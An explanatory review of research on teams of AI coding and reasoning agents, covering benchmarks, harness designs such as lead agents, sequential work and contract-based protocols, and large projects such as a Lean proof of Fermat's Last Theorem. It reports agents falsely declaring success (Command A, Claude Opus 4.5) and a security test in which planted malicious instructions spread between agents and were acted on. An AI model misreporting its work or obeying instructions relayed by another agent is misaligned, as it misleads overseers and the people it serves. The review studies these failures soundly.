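| Lead and member | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, no protocol | 403 of 651 | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The structured team beat the lone agent by five or six percentage points, reversing the collaboration gap. With about 650 tasks per arrangement, chance alone could nearly explain a margin this small, and the tasks overlap because they share features. The margin also depends on the harness. When CooperBench repeated the comparison on 50 tasks with a different agent program, the team's lead shrank to two points, or one task.

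CooperBench removed the parts of the team's harness one at a time, on the same 50 tasks, to find out which ones mattered. A few runs crashed, so the totals vary.

| Part removed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 31 of 50 |
| Scratchpad | 15 of 46 |
| Task list | 20 of 48 |
| Automatic refreshing | 30 of 50 |
| Special tool connection (MCP) | 30 of 50 |
| Protocol | 35 of 50 |

Only removing the scratchpad had an effect clearly larger than chance would produce. The task list probably helped too. The protocol made no difference on the full benchmark, where the team passed 62% without it and 61% with it. It also slowed the team down, because the lead spent some of its turns reminding the member to tick off finished items.

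Without the scratchpad, the lead has no easy way to get the member's code, so this result fits the earlier evidence that agents do better when they can see each other's work. The merge statistics also show that many pairs passed with a single patch containing both features. When two patches conflict, the evaluation program discards one and tests the other alone, so the pair can pass only if the remaining patch contains both features. Among the pairs with equal roles, just 13% had patches that merged cleanly, but 51% passed, so at least 38% must have passed with a single patch. For the structured team, 20% merged cleanly and 61% passed, so the figure is at least 41%.

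In both arrangements, most successes therefore came from one agent having the whole program in its own copy. The structured team does this on purpose, but the equal agents did it haphazardly, and it often went wrong. In 32% of their runs, both agents submitted identical patches. CooperBench found that agents who kept fetching each other's code could both end up with the same feature and lose the other.

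The member finished after a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then worked for about as long again to put the pieces together. Adding the two agents' median times gives roughly six and a half minutes of work per task, about 1.7 times as much as the lone agent needed. A fairer comparison would be with a lone agent that spends the extra time checking and repairing its own program. If that agent also gained five points, the benefit would come from the extra checking and repair rather than from having a partner.

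The lead is also a single point of failure. In 87% of the structured team's failures, the tests couldn't start, typically because the combined patch was broken or incomplete.

### Working in sequence and leaving a check behind

ParallACT showed that agents do much better when the second starts from the first one's finished code, but that the second often deletes what the first one wrote. A June 2026 follow-up, CooperBench's *CooperAgents*, tests a remedy for these deletions. It uses GPT-5.5 and the same simple agent program throughout, so only the team's arrangement changes.

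CooperBench picked 14 especially tightly linked pairs of features, judged by how many files and names their reference solutions share. Two agents working in sequence passed five of the 14, the same as a lone agent. In the most common failure, the second feature worked and the first didn't, which suggested that the second agent had broken the first agent's work. So CooperBench had the first agent write a small runnable check of its feature and leave it in the code. The second agent had to run the check and keep it passing while adding its own feature.

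| Tasks | In sequence | In sequence, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tightly linked pairs | 5 | 8 |
| 14 other linked pairs | 9 | 8 |
| 10 mixed pairs | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 20 |

The gain from five to eight came from the failures that the checks target, since the first feature recovered in all three cases and no pair got worse. If the checks made no difference and three results changed by luck, all three would be improvements one time in eight. CooperBench also designed the remedy after studying the failures in those same 14 pairs, so the other two sets are a better test. In each of those, pairs solved one fewer task with the checks. CooperBench explains that the second set had no failures of this kind, so the checks could only add work. That is plausible, but the remedy has still succeeded only on the tasks used to design it.

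Another of CooperBench's measurements makes it less clear why the checks helped. CooperBench counts a loss as caused by teamwork when a lone agent gets a feature right and the team gets it wrong. Agents working in sequence without checks had no such losses in 28 pairs, including the 14 tightly linked ones. Whenever the first feature failed in the team, the lone agent had failed it too, so the second agent may not have broken anything that was working. Writing a check also forces the first agent to test its own feature, which might help a lone agent just as much.

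### Working in parallel and taking turns after a conflict

The evidence against parallel work is firmer. When a planner divided each task into parts for agents to write at the same time, teamwork caused seven losses in the same 28 pairs, compared with none when agents worked in sequence. That difference is unlikely to be chance. On the 14 tightly linked pairs, parallel agents passed two, while agents in sequence passed five. Adding checks and an agent that repaired the merged program raised the parallel agents' passes to three.

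The planner tried to prevent conflicts by assigning each agent its own functions, but 12 of 14 merges still conflicted. The agents also had to edit shared parts of the file, such as the list of imported libraries, and nobody knows exactly which lines a feature will change until someone has written it. Some agents caused conflicts by editing outside their assigned area, while those that stayed inside it delivered incomplete features.

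CooperBench then combined the two approaches. The agents start in parallel, a program tries to merge their patches, and if the merge fails, the second agent starts again from the first one's code. This would save time whenever the two features are independent, and on a small artificial task with separate files it cut the time from 8.0 to 4.1 seconds.

On the benchmark, however, the merge failed for all 30 pairs that CooperBench tried, so parallel work never saved time. Ten of those pairs have reference solutions that merge cleanly, so the agents seem to touch more shared code than the people and models who wrote the reference solutions. About 77% of tasks have conflicting reference solutions, and this figure therefore understates how often two agents' changes will conflict.

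Small samples made the results unreliable. One combination of two changes to the harness passed six of ten tasks, against five for the unchanged team. When CooperBench doubled the sample to 20 tasks, the combination passed eight and the unchanged team passed ten. A team with an extra reviewing agent also passed six of the first ten tasks, but only ten of 20, the same as the unchanged team. The early gains are consistent with luck, because a team that passes half its tasks on average will pass at least six out of ten 38% of the time, and CooperBench tried more than a dozen variations with one run each. The gain from five to eight could also be luck, since CooperBench hasn't repeated that test.

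### Promises that a harness can check

In the January transcripts from CooperBench, agents often ignored what a partner had told them or failed to deliver what they had promised. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the harness, rather than the agents, responsible for preventing both failures. Under its Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, agents can't send each other ordinary messages and can only file two kinds of structured record.

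One kind records a finding and the code it concerns. Suppose an agent discovers that `getUserProfile` returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. It files this under the function's name. When another agent later opens that function, the harness shows that agent the finding. The second agent doesn't have to remember a message from an hour ago or realise that it matters now.

The other kind is a contract, which gives the name of a piece of code, how to call it and what it returns. The harness creates an empty placeholder from the contract, so partners can write code that uses the piece before the real version exists. When the author submits the real version, a program compares it with the contract and rejects it if they clearly differ. If the author changes the contract, every agent that relies on it has to read the new contract before finishing.

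Xue and colleagues tested this on a larger job than adding two features. Three agents had to build an entire program from a written description, following a lead agent's plan. The study used five models and three benchmarks, with 172 projects in total and three runs of each setting. Its most informative comparison is with a team that had the same plan, division of work and shared files, and differed only in sending free-form messages.

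The lone agent passed an average of 47% of the hidden tests. The team with free messages passed about 41%, so the collaboration gap also appeared with models from 2026 and a job large enough to be worth dividing. With AECP, the team passed 52% but used 46% more tokens than the lone agent. Allowing the lone agent more turns would probably not have closed the difference, because it stopped by itself before reaching its limit in 97% of runs.

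The benefit over a lone agent was smallest for the strongest model. With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP scored 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.68 on another, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 for a lone agent. Claude Sonnet 5 gained much more on the first benchmark, scoring 0.55 alone and 0.66 with AECP. The Opus 4.8 team scored only 0.52 and 0.51 with free messages, so for that model the structured records mainly made up for the losses that free messages had caused.

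Xue and colleagues also had a model label how the free-message teams used their tokens. About 27% went to exploring code that another agent had already explored, and 22% to redoing work because of incompatible decisions. With AECP and Claude Opus 4.6, the harness caught at least one submission in 54% of projects that broke the contract its agent had just written in a fixed format.

The automatic comparison covers only what a program can read from the code without running it. It would catch a function that the author promised as `mult` and delivered as `multiply`, but not one that has the right name and inputs and calculates the wrong answer. An agent that has to read a revised contract may still fail to adapt its own code.

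Xue and colleagues also let the lead choose the number of agents. On one benchmark of 104 projects, it chose a single agent for 39, including all 26 that the benchmark rates as easy. The average score stayed at 0.66 and the average time fell by 19%. On those 39 projects, one agent did as well as three in a little over half the time.

Removing free messages also improved security in a test where the researchers planted malicious instructions in one agent and told it to pass them on. In the free-message team, the instructions reached another agent in 19 of 20 cases, and another agent acted on them in eight. With AECP, the instructions never reached another agent, because there was no message to carry them. The test didn't cover instructions hidden inside a finding or a contract.

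### Promises about physical steps

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A has to hand over wooden planks if B is supposed to make the table, or the finished table if A is.

Each agent sends a short list of the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take, instead of chatting. If the two lists fit together, they become a commitment. The partner has to do its part only after the game's inventory shows that the planks changed hands. A complete request spells out the partner's steps, so an ordinary program can carry them out without calling a model again.

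In the main comparison, small models that the researchers had trained for the job completed all 128 tasks whether they sent these short lists, a more verbose structured format or free text, so there was no gap to close. The short lists did cut the median time to reach a commitment, from 7.1 seconds with free text to 2.3 seconds. The verbose format carried the same information as the short lists but also took 7.1 seconds, so the time was saved by writing less, not by the structure itself. With a much larger DeepSeek model, the short lists led to success in 768 of 768 trials and free dialogue in 766.

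On kinds of task that hadn't appeared in training, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that decided again after each step. The two groups also had different training, so longer commitments may not explain the whole difference.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave the DeepSeek model wrong feedback about who should make the item. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and kept every one, but they didn't complete a single task as assigned. This is the most useful result for judging remedies of this type because it shows that checking whether agents keep their promises can't reveal that they promised the wrong thing.

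### Training models to work together

Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap to training and want developers to train models directly for collaboration. Evidence on whether this works for general-purpose agents is limited.

Training can teach agents to use a partner's messages in one narrow task. Shi and colleagues trained small networks to choose the next move in a split maze. In each of four rounds, they trained a new network from scratch, which saw half the map and the message from the previous round. The share of solved mazes rose with every round when the messages were probabilities, but not when they were single moves. Since each network started from scratch, the improvement must have come through the messages. These networks did far better than ready-made language models on the same type of maze, but they can't do anything else. When Shi and colleagues deliberately distorted the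 probabilities, success fell from round to round. A correction that took the previous message into account recovered nearly all of the loss, which supports the theory better than the tests with language models do.

Older research suggests that such skills may not carry over to new partners. Davidson and colleagues review two decades of work in which programs learned to cooperate by trial and error. Programs that train together often develop a private code suited to their one task, which people and other programs may not understand. A few projects have trained programs to work with unfamiliar partners and made progress on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. But those partners share a small set of possible moves, which makes coordination much easier than in an open conversation.

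Davidson and colleagues point to two projects from 2025, CollabLLM and SWEET-RL, that train language models to work better with people, using other language models to play the people. Whether this also helps two agents work together is an open question. CooperBench has published a version of a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, called "cooperator". Its full name includes "sft", which normally stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good behaviour.

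A convincing test would measure the same model before and after training, both alone and in a pair. If the solo score rises as much as the paired score, the model has become better at the task and the gap hasn't changed. The test should also include partners without this training, because two copies that trained together might just have learned a private format.

### Better partners or less to coordinate

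Relay inference is the best evidence that ready-made agents can coordinate better than they usually do. After o3 left, the weak models still had to exchange information and agree on every move, and they did it more successfully because they had a good scheme to follow. They didn't learn to propose a scheme themselves, so they would presumably start the next game without o3 as badly as before.

Teams that work in sequence or appoint a lead do better on code, mainly because their agents have less to agree on. One agent ends up with both features in front of it, as a lone agent would, which explains why these teams match a lone agent or narrowly beat it, and why they save no time on tightly linked work. AECP handles part of the coordination for the agents. They still have to decide what to promise and adapt when a promise changes, but the harness stores, delivers and compares the promises. Correcting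 the probabilities on mazes also leaves the agents themselves unchanged, since a separate program fixes what they report.

For a company that runs all its own agents, the sensible choice today is to appoint a lead agent, have the agents work in sequence, or use a strict harness. When the agents have different owners, one side can still write a better opening message or train its own model, but these remedies have been tested in the fewest experiments.

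## Evidence from large teams of agents doing real work

Large teams of agents have written a C compiler, a database and computer-checked versions of some of the longest proofs in mathematics, although pairs of agents often fail to add two small features to one program. Most accounts of these projects come from companies that sell the agents, but several also describe team arrangements that failed.

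### A proof in 29,500 pieces

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines. People sometimes set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

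The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent can split a statement, and the other agents can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on.

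The graph works because exact statements define how the parts of the proof fit together. In outline, a counterexample to the theorem would produce a particular curve. One branch of the proof shows that this curve must have a property called modularity, and another shows that it can't. Agents on the two branches only have to agree on what each branch will prove, which a Lean statement specifies precisely. The agents in the `groupby` task had to reach the same kind of agreement through messages, where a wrong default value went unnoticed.

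Prove2Me also checks each proof against the statements it relies on, even if those statements are still unproved, so a missing proof doesn't delay agents whose work depends on it. When an agent proved the last open statement, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

Agents can't use Lean to find out in advance whether a statement is true, though, and a false one could waste the work of everyone who builds on it. So other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, includes a lemma that one reviewing agent approved on the last morning. Before anyone had written a proof that used it, another agent calculated a case that the first had only argued about and found that the lemma was false.

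The agents also ran into a small grounding problem. One file failed because two different things in the Lean library are named "Gamma". Lean reported the term as ambiguous, but nothing warned the Grok 3 agents that read (1,2) as different cells.

Keeping the pieces separate reduced the need for coordination but led to a lot of repetition, because agents redid some of the work. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of text found elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

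Checking the pieces separately also didn't show that they formed one sound proof together. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which two independent checking programs accepted.

### From dozens of agents to a thousand

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a person directing them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. Each helper had its own branch of the code, and a grader checked every proof submitted to the shared main version. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database.

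The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, with between 10 and 40 times as many agents. The second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to aim for and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so these figures don't measure how well teams scale. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the first proof possible. The second run suggests that agents mainly need a reliable shared record of the project, which a general-purpose database can also hold.

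Some failures in runs of this size have nothing to do with collaboration. When 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Success rates alone would not distinguish these runs from ones in which the agents failed to coordinate.

A still larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents a blueprint with 108 milestones, based on 139 papers and books (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

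The original mathematicians had already divided much of the proof into parts, because it was spread over more than 500 articles and its intermediate results had to be stated clearly enough for other authors to use. The check still exposed a flaw in one published argument, which the project had to work around.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team that got stuck and recovered when the division of work changed. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. They had no planner and did not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

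This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one enormous job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the agents making progress again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled both of two particular files, and not when it handled just one of them, so Carlini had to add a method for finding such pairs.

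After two weeks and almost $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. The result was partly due to the model rather than the team's organisation, since in Carlini's earlier trials Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large project. Even with Opus 4.6, new features frequently broke old ones towards the end of the project.

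### Locks, planners and 70,000 merge conflicts

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried several designs for teams of coding agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first, in which agents of equal rank chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file that an agent had to lock before changing. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they held locks for too long or failed to release them. Replacing the locks made the system sturdier, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

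Cursor then introduced planners, which study the code and create tasks, and workers, which each complete one task. In the final design that Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, workers don't communicate with each other and have no information about the larger project. Each has its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Hundreds of these agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week, although Lin later said the result was far from polished software.

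Strict checking slowed Cursor's team of agents. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way, much as agents had with the Linux kernel. Lin decided to tolerate small errors until an agent fixed them. Late in the compiler project, Carlini instead tightened the tests so that new features couldn't break old ones. Prove2Me avoids this dilemma because agents can build on a statement before anyone has proved it.

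Most of these lessons come from watching one team at a time. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, offers something better, a comparison of Cursor's old and new designs on the same task, with the same models and time budget. The teams had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. These are the results with xAI's Grok 4.5 in every role:

| | Old design | New design |
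|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Many of the extra packages came from planners that had no information about each other and built the same thing twice. In the new design, planners record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference that the compiler checks. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. During the browser project, Lin had thought workers could handle conflicts themselves, so advice from one project may not hold for the next.

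The drop in conflicts is smaller when measured per change. The old team made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's pace, so the new team made roughly 1,000 in two hours and perhaps 2,000 in four. Conflicts may therefore have fallen only from about one per change to one for every two changes. Much of the improvement came from agents making far fewer changes while reaching a better result.

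After four hours, teams with the new design passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old design. All the teams with the new design later reached 100%. But Cursor chose this task because its old design had struggled with it. Cursor had also wanted to include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into "runaway spirals" and there was no time to adjust the prompts, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. The claim that the new design won with every combination of models therefore leaves out one that had gone badly, as Lin discloses in a footnote.

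The SQLite results are also more encouraging about mixing models than the maze results. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, while a team with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565 for similar quality. Cursor's workers only have to follow detailed instructions, whereas a weak partner in a maze also has to supply half of the map.

### The missing solo baseline

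Without a solo baseline, a finished project can't show whether its team had a collaboration gap. Lin began the browser project with single agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 soon lost track of the work and declared success too early. But the later teams mostly ran on other models, so the comparison is only informal. Lin's "solo" SQLite runs don't provide a baseline either, because "solo" there seems to mean one model in every role, not one agent working alone.

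A solo run of the Fermat project would have been impractical. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would take a single agent almost two years at 100 tokens per second. A solo run of the compiler project would have been feasible, and would have shown how much the other 15 agents added. The team produced 140 million tokens in two weeks. A single agent could generate that many in about 16 days at 100 tokens per second, though it would have needed longer because it would also have had to wait for tests.

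A team's size and speed don't show whether its agents coordinated. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* presents this as a success for coordinated agents. But the 88 hours would fit equally well if the agents had built on each other's ideas or if they had tried many ideas separately until one worked.

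Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested that difference in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They compared the results of teams that could share findings through a common folder with the best result from the same number of agents working independently. This is a stricter baseline than a single agent because both sides have the same number of attempts.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of agents that could communicate solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, though even the largest teams solved less than a tenth of the tasks. In another test, agents had to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. The best program from four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working independently was 3,160 bytes. A team of four got its program down to 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best human solution of 2,461 bytes.

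These agents didn't depend on each other the way partners with split maps do. Each had the whole problem and could ignore the folder without getting stuck. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

A project led from Tsinghua University has built a system that has translated four major theorems from the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The system runs independent tasks in parallel but makes one change at a time to results that could affect the whole proof. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. By contrast, the paired agents in CooperBench's tests of tightly linked features saved no time, because their patches always conflicted.

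Anthropic also compared a team with a lone agent on research questions, using older models. Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would rise to 76. The test was Anthropic's own, and part of the gain may come from extra computing, since several agents searching at once can read more than one can. The team did especially well on questions with several independent directions to explore.

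### Whether separable and checkable work explains the successes

Large teams may succeed because their work separates into parts, because a proof checker or test suite catches parts that don't fit, and because a planner or person assigns the parts. The projects differ enough to test each explanation.

| Project | Who chose the tasks | What checked the parts during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | Agents, using a shared graph | Lean and reviewing agents |
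| Fermat, second run | A lead agent | Lean and a grader |
| Finite simple groups | Staff, with a blueprint | Lean |
| C compiler | Each agent for itself | Test suites and GCC |
| SQLite, new design | Planner agents | The Rust compiler and reviewing agents |

The compiler project is the best evidence that agents do better when their work can be divided into separate parts. The same model with the same system of locks did well on separate tests, got stuck on one large job, and recovered once Carlini found a way to divide it. The project also shows that people can sometimes make a job separable when it isn't at first. Translating an existing program may be easier to divide, because the old version shows how its parts fit together. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how 64 copies of an early Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of moving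 Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to another programming language in 11 days.

The experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that checking matters too, but agents don't always need a ready-made test suite. The SQLite teams never saw the suite that Cursor used to grade them. They could check their work with the Rust compiler, which rejects code that calls a renamed function such as `mult` by its old name. Most CooperBench tasks use Python, where the same mistake normally causes no error until that line runs.

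Large teams also keep working after they merge their code, an advantage this explanation leaves out. If a change breaks something, the agent that made it or another agent can repair it. The pairs in the original CooperBench experiment and in ParallACT could not make repairs after merging, though CooperBench's later teams with a lead agent could. Giving those pairs a few turns after the merge would show how much of their gap comes from this restriction.

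A planner seems less essential. The compiler team had none, the agents in the first Fermat run could choose pieces from the graph, and the teams that Park and colleagues tested had no assigned roles. Cursor's team of agents with equal status failed, but those agents were all queuing to edit one file. Carlini's compiler agents had a separate lock for each task and a long list of failing tests to choose from. An accurate list of open tasks may be enough, and a planner is one way to produce it.

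Planners can also have trouble coordinating with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and result. They struggle when they have to work with long-lived peers and nobody is clearly in charge. Cursor's workers take a task and return a report, much as a tool would. Its planners were closer to peers, and they built the same components twice and kept undoing each other's changes to the same files.

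## What these tests can and cannot say about cooperative AI

A pair of agents may score below a lone agent because they cooperate badly, or because the lone agent had an easier task, a more helpful prompt or a better view of the work. Even a flawless test of whether two agents can work together wouldn't show whether they would share a scarce resource, or whether a well-coordinated team behaves safely.

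### Lost information or poor coordination

GPT-5's drop of 20 percentage points on CooperBench combines the effect of splitting the information with the effect of working through a partner. CooperBench doesn't separate the two because it has no equivalent of the maze runs in which Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent both split maps.

CooperBench can be well defended on this point because its agents could send each other any text, so either could have pasted its whole assignment into its first message. An agent that leaves out what its partner needs has coordinated badly, and it makes sense to count that against the pair. The ParallACT results from Mediratta and colleagues suggest that such a message could help a lot. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched a lone agent once each agent had its partner's request, though their instructions were also somewhat different.

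The defence is incomplete because a lone coder can also run the program with both features in it, which no message enables a CooperBench pair to do. Dividing the work can lower scores even when one agent knows both requests. With a planner and two subagents, the open-weight models in ParallACT averaged 46% on contradictory tasks and 59% on complementary tasks. When one agent did everything, the averages were 60% and 72%.

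A simulated clinic from Paliskara and colleagues separates the two effects much as the maze test does. Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. For each one, an agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient before a deadline and rebook the displaced patient. The facts about a patient's urgency all arrive in one call in half of the 24 scenarios and are spread over two to five calls in the other half. Either a single agent takes every call, or each caller has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. The table shows how often both patients got a suitable appointment.

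| Model | Lone agent, facts in one call | Lone agent, facts spread out | Team, facts in one call | Team, facts spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 59.6% | 85.2% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 84.6% | 71.1% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points lower alone and 36 points lower as a team when the facts were spread out, so its main difficulty was pooling facts between agents. Sonnet 5 lost 29 points even when it worked alone, so most of its 40-point loss as a team had little to do with collaboration. Opus 5's teams were 12 to 14 points behind in both cases. Their agents often had all the facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

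Gaps are also hard to compare between models, because the same drop in points is a larger share of a weak model's solo score than of a strong model's. Khatua and colleagues therefore also calculate retention, the share of solo performance that a pair keeps, averaged over levels of difficulty. Retention can mislead too. By a simple ratio of overall pass rates, Qwen3-30B keeps the largest share of the five models they tested, about 73%, but its pairs complete only 5% of the tasks. Readers need the solo score, the team score and the gap between them.

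### Hurried agents and a model as grader

The maze prompt says that the game "is timed for speed" and will go on a leader board, "so hurry up!" Lone agents read the same line, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But it could easily hurt pairs more, because a hurried agent may skip sharing its map, a step that lone agents don't need.

The two prompts also differ in how much they encourage planning, which may matter more. Only the lone agent is told that it has one shot and should plan its moves carefully. The pair is told instead that it can take only one action per turn, which may encourage the agents to think only one step ahead. Pairs that planned further ahead scored much higher, so this wording could explain part of the gap.

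In defence of the test, paired agents do read in their prompt that they will need to share information about the maze, and strong models planned ahead without any reminder. The wording can't explain the large differences between models, since they all read the same prompt. It may have widened the gap for weaker models. Rerunning their pairs with the planning advice and without the pressure to hurry would show by how much. Davidson and colleagues noticed one problem with the instructions too late to change them. Command A, a model from Cohere, sometimes reported that it had reached the goal when it hadn't, so they treat its score as a lower bound.

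GPT-4.1, the grader, might misread conversations or favour OpenAI's models. Davidson and colleagues checked for this using up to 40 games from each of 15 models, with each model paired with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 graded every game twice more, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded it once. On whether a pair had solved the maze, GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was 0.87 and agreement among the three graders was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found no sign that a grader favoured its own developer's models.

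Agreement was higher for lone agents, at 0.99 and 0.91, probably because they give their route as a list, while the grader has to reconstruct a pair's route from a conversation. Grading errors therefore affect pairs more, but they probably don't cause the gap. At least one of the other models graded differently 29% of the games that GPT-4.1 counted as solved, and only 5% of those it counted as failed, so stricter grading would tend to lower the pairs' scores. GPT-5 is an exception, because its recorded failures were mistakes by the scoring program.

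Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 lost games because they split up. In one, the first agent announced that it was moving down, and the second noted this and moved right. Splitting up gains nothing in this test, because agents learn about cells from their maps, not by visiting them, and it ignores the rule that both must agree on each move. However, two people lost in a real maze might sensibly split up to cover more ground, and unclear instructions are partly to blame for the zero such a game receives. Davidson and colleagues consider these games rare, and nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

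### The harness is part of what the test measures

CooperBench gives each agent a private copy of the program and delivers messages that nobody checks. Switching to other harnesses raised the scores of GPT-5.5 pairs from well below a lone agent's score to slightly above it. A pair's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

Khatua and colleagues chose the sparse setup to measure how well the models themselves cooperate, and they argue that imposed roles and protocols hide a weakness instead of removing it. This is a good reason to keep the harness simple, especially for studying agents that meet without shared tools. But private copies and unchecked messages are also a harness, and a restrictive one, because programmers can normally look at each other's code before they merge it.

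A harness can also produce failures that look like inconsiderate behaviour. In another environment built by Paliskara and colleagues, groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip through their own agents, and one person makes a specific request, such as for only a side dish. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

Many of the agents that seemed to ignore the request had never seen it. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But the message had entered that agent's context before it acted in only 47–67% of those runs, because the platform let agents check out with messages still waiting. The researchers reran failed games with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, Opus 5 honored the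 request in 73% of the reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without it.

Instructions can have just as large an effect. In the clinic, telling agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use facts from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The lone agent's 84.3% seems to come from runs without this advice, which might have helped it too. Still, a team whose score rises by 25 points after three instructions already had the ability to do the job.

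### The comparison with human teams

In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues wrote that their result "contrasts sharply with human teams", which typically become more productive when someone joins. They offered no measurements of human pairs. In June, Stanford HAI repeated the contrast with an example. One agent warned its partner that adding both of their features to the same section would cause a merge conflict, and the partner said it would do so anyway. Stanford HAI suggested that people would probably not do this because it would damage trust.

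That is a guess about people, and the move isn't always bad. Most of the GPT-5.5 pairs that later passed CooperBench tasks did so with one patch containing both features. It works if the partner then leaves that section alone, and people would have to agree on that too.

The human pairs that Khatua and colleagues added in October, which solved nine out of ten tasks, support the contrast much better. Even if lone developers solved every task, the human collaboration gap on these tasks would be at most about ten percentage points. The result doesn't show that a second developer made the work faster or better, as originally claimed. Testing that would require giving the tasks to lone developers as well and timing the work.

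The original claim is doubtful as a general rule. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the project, and doubling a team from four people to eight raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from six to 28. But Brooks was writing about newcomers to large projects in trouble. Two developers who start on two small features together avoid most of these problems, so his observation doesn't conflict with the human results on CooperBench.

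HiddenBench also suggests that people lose something by working in groups, but less than agents do. On the three tasks that people attempted, the gap was 22 points for people and 50 for GPT-4.1.

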